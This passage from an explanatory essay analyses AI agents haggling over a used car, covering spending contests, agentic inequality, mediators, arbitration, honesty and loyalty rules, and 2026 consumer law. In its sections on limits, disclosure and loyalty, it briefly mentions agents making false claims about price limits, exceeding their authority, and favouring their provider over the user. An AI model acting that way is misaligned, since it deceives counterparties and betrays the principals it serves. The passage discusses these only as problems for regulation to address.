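| Buyer's gain after spending | $1,000 | $250 |
| Dealer's gain after spending | $1,000 | $2,250 |
| Part of the surplus spent | 50% | 37.5% |

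Both sides still spend the same amount, but the dealer gets three times as much effort for the money. The buyer's 25% share also understates the inequality, because once each side has paid for its agent, the buyer keeps only a tenth of what is left.

If AI became cheaper for both sides equally, none of these figures would change. If the price of effort halved, each side would buy twice as much, spend the same amount and end up with the same share. Budish and colleagues found something similar in financial trading, where machines got much faster but the profit available stayed the same.

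How much the two sides waste depends on how decisive effort is. A more general version of the model raises x and y to a power r:

buyer share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

At r = 0.2, equal rivals spend only 10% of the surplus, and a dealer whose effort costs a third as much as its rival's gets about 55% of the surplus, for a price of about $20,220. A speed race is the other extreme, since a firm that is a millionth of a second ahead takes the whole prize. In theory, two equal rivals in such a race will on average spend as much as the prize is worth.

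For haggling, r is probably closer to the low end. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably get it a better deal, and using a stronger model in Project Deal moved prices by about an eighth. But these experiments compared models or reasoning time and didn't let people choose how much to spend, so we can't determine r from them.

The model's estimate of how much a household would spend is also probably too high. Few people would pay $1,000 for help with one car, and an agent they already use for other tasks costs little extra. Some of the spending is also profit for AI companies rather than a loss to society. If a buyer pays an AI company $100 for computing that costs the company $20, the other $80 is profit, though the buyer and the dealer together are still $100 worse off.

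### Who can afford the better agent?

A dealer can test its agent's instructions once and use them on a thousand customers, so it needs less effort per car. Sharp and colleagues call the wider problem *agentic inequality*, and in the August 2026 revision of their paper they attribute it to differences in access to agents and in the agents' quality and number.

Someone without an agent, or without the skills to use one, can't compete. Access to a model isn't enough, because a working agent also needs supporting software and connections to other systems. An agent's quality includes its speed, reliability and temperament as well as its intelligence, and a very clever agent may be no help in a car deal if it can't reach a dealer database. Having several agents helps because they can pursue different approaches at once, though the benefit falls off quickly if they are all alike.

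The price of agents could widen each of these gaps. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, with better planning, more tools and large teams of agents costing extra. But they say a good-enough tier may handle most everyday tasks if the gains from better models taper off. This corresponds to a low r in the contest model, where a large difference in effort has little effect on the price.

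Pattison and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether this would be worse than today's inequality. Societies already accept that some people can afford better lawyers than others. A household that haggles for itself may have to work ten times as hard as the dealer for the same effect, which would give it a 9% share in the contest model with r = 1. If an agent cut that to three times as hard, the household's share would rise to 25%, and its gain after spending would rise from about $33 to $250.

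But the two sides also spend more when the contest is closer. As the disadvantage falls from tenfold to threefold, their total spending on the contest over the car rises from about $660 to $1,500, because both have more to gain from trying harder. An agent that makes the split fairer could therefore leave them with less to divide.

### How far does the comparison go?

When agents haggle over the price of a car, any dollar the better agent wins comes from the other side, as in the trading firms' race. But haggling usually lacks the race's worst feature, because a slightly better agent wins only a slightly better price rather than the whole surplus.

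Some markets for agents could become speed races, though. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal so often that sellers had good reason to pay for faster replies. Agents could also race over stale quotes. Suppose a new tariff makes used cars worth $1,000 more while a dealer has a binding online offer at the old price. Buyers' agents would race to accept it, and the dealer's agent would race to withdraw it. Dealers might respond by making fewer binding offers or charging everyone a little more, as market makers do when they widen their spreads.

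The comparison is weaker when a better agent creates value. If an agent that costs $100 more finds the warranty trade from the first car example, which adds $500 of value, the two sides are $400 better off together. Preventing deadlock is also worth paying for. If better agents raised the chance of a sale from 90% to 98%, the average gain on a $4,000 surplus would be $320.

How much of this value remains depends on the kind of deal. When only the price is at stake, the leading models already close nearly every worthwhile deal, so spending more on agents would mostly move the price. But in the AgenticPay negotiations, which covered several terms at once, agents missed roughly a third or more of the possible value. A better agent could still be worth buying for a contract like that, even if the other side bought one too.

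Households also have less at stake in the trading race than in bargaining over a car. An investor who buys shares once a year doesn't need a fast machine, because competing market makers post prices that anyone can accept. The race adds only about 50 pence to a £10,000 trade. A car buyer usually has no such public price, and in the contest with three-to-one costs, the weaker side pays $1,000 more for a single car.

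## Which rules could make deals between agents fairer?

The spending contest over the car wastes money because neither side can safely cut its spending alone. A rule that binds both sides could help, and other rules address other failures. Few of them have a record with AI agents:

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Wasteful spending, deadlock | Theory |
| Multimatum | Unequal bargaining power | Theory |
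| Final-offer arbitration | Extreme demands | Decades of use between people |
| Block on deals beyond a limit | Deals at a loss | Problem measured, remedy only proposed |
| Honesty rule | Misleading claims | Problem measured, remedy only proposed |
| Training on joint gains | Wasted value | Tests in simulated games |
| Guaranteed minimum agent | Capability gap | Problem measured, remedy only proposed |
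| Disclosure and duty of loyalty | Hidden conflicts of interest | Partly law, effect on prices unknown |

### Changing which agents people choose

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an agent as a game that principals play before any haggling starts. In their example, two firms bargain over a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models create more value. The tool does too, but it also shifts bargaining power to the second firm. These are the payoffs after paying for the agents, with the first firm's first:

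| | Firm 1: expensive | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Firm 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Firm 2: expensive + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Firm 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm earns more with the cheap model, and the second earns more with the cheap model and the tool, no matter what the other firm does. With these choices they earn 3.90 each, but both would earn more if they bought expensive models and left out the tool.

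A mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, could change this game by banning the tool. Both firms would still choose cheap models, but their total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm's payoff would rise from 3.90 to 4.62, while the second's would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. That condition would rule out this ban. It would also rule out any change to the price of a car, because every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the dealer loses.

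A mediator can encourage better choices by promising payments instead of banning options. Suppose two firms' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both use ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first firm a bonus of 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second firm doesn't. The first firm then does best with ordinary language whatever the second chooses, so the second does best by choosing it too, and the mediator never has to pay.

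That result favours the first firm. The mediator could treat them equally by tossing a coin and telling both which format to use. Each firm then has an expected payoff of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it. But a household that buys one car every few years would get only one toss, so it couldn't rely on other deals to make up for a bad result.

A mediator that knows more than the parties can also help by choosing what to tell them. For example, a car platform could publish recent sale prices so that neither agent badly misjudges what the other will accept.

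All these payoffs are invented to illustrate the theory. The remedies also need someone with power over both sides, such as a platform that can ban a tool or charge for access. Nobody has that power over two agents bargaining by email.

### Why a mediator can't just name the midpoint

Suppose each agent reports its limit to a mediator in confidence, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the two. Honest reports of $22,000 and $18,000 give a price of $20,000. But either agent could misstate its limit by $3,000. The gains, with the buyer's first, are:

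| | Dealer reports $18,000 | Dealer reports $21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports $22,000** | $2,000, $2,000 | $500, $3,500 |
| **Buyer reports $19,000** | $3,500, $500 | No deal |

If the other side is honest, lying earns an extra $1,500. If both lie, the mediator finds no price that suits both, so there is no sale. On average, lying earns more than honesty if the other side has more than a one in four chance of being honest. In the equilibrium where both sides use the same strategy, each lies three quarters of the time. About 56% of sales then fail, and each side's average gain drops from $2,000 to $875.

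Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no procedure can fully solve this without a subsidy when limits are private. But a mediator can remove the reason to lie by setting a price based on what similar cars have sold for, before hearing from either side. Each agent can then only accept or refuse, so negotiating skill doesn't affect the price.

A fixed price prevents some sales that would benefit both sides. If the price is $20,000, a buyer with a limit of $19,500 can't buy a car that the dealer would have sold for $18,000. When both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $15,000 to $25,000, a fixed price of $20,000 captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the sealed offers analysed by Chatterjee and Samuelson.

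### Offering a range instead of a price

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a procedure that doesn't require anyone to judge what a fair price is. One party offers a set of possible deals. The other party either picks a deal from that set or rejects the set and offers a different one, from which the first party must choose. The second set has to be at least as large as the first, so if the first party offers only a few deals that favor itself, the other party can reply with an equally small set that favors them instead.

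For the car, suppose the rules allow any price from $18,000 to $22,000, and the dealer goes first.

1. The dealer offers a range m dollars wide. The best one for the dealer runs from $22,000 − m to $22,000. A buyer who accepts it picks the lowest price, $22,000 − m.
2. A buyer who rejects it can offer the cheapest range of the same width, from $18,000 to $18,000 + m. The dealer then picks the highest price, $18,000 + m.
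3. The buyer accepts the dealer's range only if $22,000 − m is no higher than $18,000 + m, so m must be at least $2,000. A wider range gives the buyer a lower price to pick, and a narrower one leads to a rejection and a price below $20,000. The dealer therefore offers $20,000 to $22,000, and the buyer takes $20,000.

The price is the same if the buyer goes first. Patience doesn't affect the price either, because the procedure ends after at most two offers. Under Rubinstein's rules, the buyer with a patience of 0.7 would have paid $21,243.

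More generally, Echenique and Núñez give each deal a score for each party, which is the fraction of allowed deals that the party likes no better than that one. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, rational parties choose a deal that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. At $20,000, both scores are 50%.

Whoever decides which deals are allowed therefore has a lot of power. If the range ran up to $24,000, the same steps would lead to a price of $21,000, so dealers would have a reason to lobby the platform for a higher ceiling. Echenique and Núñez also prove that changing how the rules measure the size of a set can make almost any efficient deal the "compromise".

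Their model doesn't let either side walk away, so it can't handle a dealer who has a better offer from another customer. It also assumes that the parties know each other's preferences. Those are easy to know when the parties are haggling only over price, but much harder when they also have to settle a warranty and a delivery date. Applying the same rules to both sides also doesn't guarantee equal shares. When two people divide a dollar and one feels guiltier about getting the larger share, that person ends up with less than half. An agent trained to be considerate might be at the same disadvantage.

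Final-offer arbitration also discourages greedy offers. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one rather than split the difference. Major League Baseball has used this method for pay disputes since 1974.

Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to the price it considers fair. Both agents think that price is equally likely to be anywhere from $19,000 to $21,000. The best offers are then $21,000 for the dealer and $19,000 for the buyer, and each wins half the time. If the dealer asked for $22,000 instead, its chance of winning would fall to 25%, and the average price would fall from $20,000 to $19,750. If the agents could predict the arbitrator's fair price to within $100, their best offers would be only $200 apart.

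Unlike the multimatum, this requires an arbitrator who knows what the car is worth. It is also risky, because one side wins outright. A buyer who dreads paying $21,000 would offer more than $19,000 to be safer, and would pay more on average. A human arbitrator would cost too much for most car sales. An AI arbitrator might be cheap, but both sides would look for ways to manipulate it.

### Limits on what agents may do

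Software that blocks deals beyond the principal's limit would be easy to add and would prevent the loss-making contracts that some weak models accepted. For contracts with several terms, though, the software would need a formula for what each term is worth.

Another safeguard is for agents to ask their principals before acting. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator, suggests in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that agents should get confirmation before high-risk actions and keep detailed logs. Confirmation takes time, and people may make good deals worse, as some players in *Choose Your Agent* did when they shrank the trades an AI advisor proposed.

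An honesty rule would forbid false claims, such as the bread seller's invented minimum price. It may be easier to enforce against AI agents than against people, because an auditor can compare an agent's messages with the limit in its instructions. But regulators would have to decide whether bluffing about a limit counts as lying. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers generally treat statements about what a client would accept as a normal part of negotiating. A rule that bound only one side would also give that side a worse deal. In the midpoint example, an honest agent facing a dishonest one gets $500 of the $4,000.

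Training agents to increase their combined gain has reduced waste in simulated games, but it doesn't teach them how to divide that gain. A regulator could require companies to reward equal shares in training as well, but it would then need to inspect how they train their models.

### Better access and more disclosure

A government or platform could guarantee every buyer an agent of a minimum quality. Project Deal suggests this could help, since giving both sides the same model would have cancelled nearly all of the price difference there. But dealers could still buy better agents, so the minimum would have to keep rising. Someone would also have to pay for the guarantee, and a platform that provided agents for free might design them to serve its own interests.

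Even a good agent can't help consumers if sellers block it. Van Loo (2026) writes in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against shopping tools, and that Amazon and others are now using them successfully against AI agents. Draft text in *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023) would give consumers the right to use a digital assistant and bar traders from blocking it.

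Disclosure rules could require companies to reveal which model acts for whom and who pays its provider. This might help people who don't notice that their agent is costing them money. But Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, point out that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and who have an alternative to switch to. Users may also never see the options their agent rejected.

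Telling the dealer about the buyer's model could even backfire. If the dealer's agent knew that the model tended to give way quickly, it could hold out for a higher price. It would be safer to tell the buyer and a regulator, but not the dealer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose digital credentials that would let a seller check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the agent is authorised to do. Agents currently present their users' own credentials, so the seller can't tell when an agent exceeds its authority. But a credential showing that the agent may spend up to $22,000 would reveal the buyer's limit to the seller.

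### What the law says in 2026

Deals made by AI agents can already be binding. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. The act lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. So a buyer usually can't get out of paying a bad price just because an agent agreed to it.

In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns firms that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Their agents must not mislead customers, and firms should disclose that an agent is an AI if this might affect a customer's decision. Firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The rules may still change, as Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that British regulators sought views until September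 on how to manage the risks of AI agents.

In the EU, consumer directives already cover misleading and aggressive sales practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would replace one of them with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban manipulative online interfaces and allow the Commission to fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It would also ban harmful personalised prices based on profiling, but only when the seller is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, so that ban would not protect most car buyers.

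The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate shopping agents, among other things, according to the headline of Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

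In 2025, the European Law Institute published a more specific European proposal, the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The rules come from legal experts and have no legal force. According to the *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, consumers could confirm or object to an assistant's decisions, or opt out entirely. The rules also deal with conflicts of interest and limit when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own.

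These laws and proposals mostly concern how a firm sells and rarely how much it charges. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms exempts the price from review if the contract states it in plain language. A dealer's agent could haggle an impatient buyer up to $21,900 without lying or breaking any of these rules.

### Who owes the buyer loyalty?

Human agents, such as lawyers, owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why US law doesn't automatically extend this duty to AI agents. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the software can't owe anyone a duty. The company behind it probably doesn't owe one either, because an agency relationship requires the principal, in this case the user, to directly control the agent's actions.

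Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would partly fill this gap. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a full duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run agents. Those companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering customers towards their partners, and get consent for certain high-stakes actions. They could use a customer's data only to carry out that customer's instructions, unless the customer agreed to other uses.

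The rule on data would matter most when one company supplies both agents, because it would stop the company from using the buyer's limit to help the dealer. But the proposal would start with regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare, so car buyers might have to wait. Enforcement would also be difficult, because users can't easily see a breach and each one may cost them too little to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Consumer Reports' *CR Innovation Initiative* plans to test benchmarks for measuring an agent's loyalty.

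Even perfect loyalty wouldn't make the split equal. If the buyer is in a hurry, a loyal dealer's agent should take advantage of it.

### Could an equal-split rule backfire?

A rule could require equal splits, but the side in the stronger position might then refuse to trade. For example, if an equal split set the price at $20,000, a dealer with a $21,000 offer from another customer would refuse to sell. Dividing only what the two sides gain over their alternatives would save the sale, but it would bring back much of the inequality the rule was meant to remove.

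Equal splits can also discourage investment. Suppose the dealer could spend $600 on repairs that would make the car worth $1,000 more to the buyer. If the dealer gets only half of the extra $1,000, it would lose $100 on the repairs, so it won't make them even though they would create $400 of value. The rule could let the dealer recover the $600 before splitting the rest, leaving it $200 better off. But someone would have to check the repair bill, because the dealer would have a reason to inflate it.

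Free bargaining has the same problem, because a dealer who expects to get half of the surplus by haggling won't pay for the repairs. A dealer who expects 75% will, but then the buyer expects only a quarter and has less reason to invest. Suppose a $450 home charger would make a used electric car worth $1,000 more to the buyer. Buying the charger before the negotiation pays off if the buyer expects half of the surplus, but not if the buyer expects a quarter. An equal-split rule would therefore discourage some investments by dealers and encourage some by buyers. Which effect is larger depends on who has the more valuable improvements to make.
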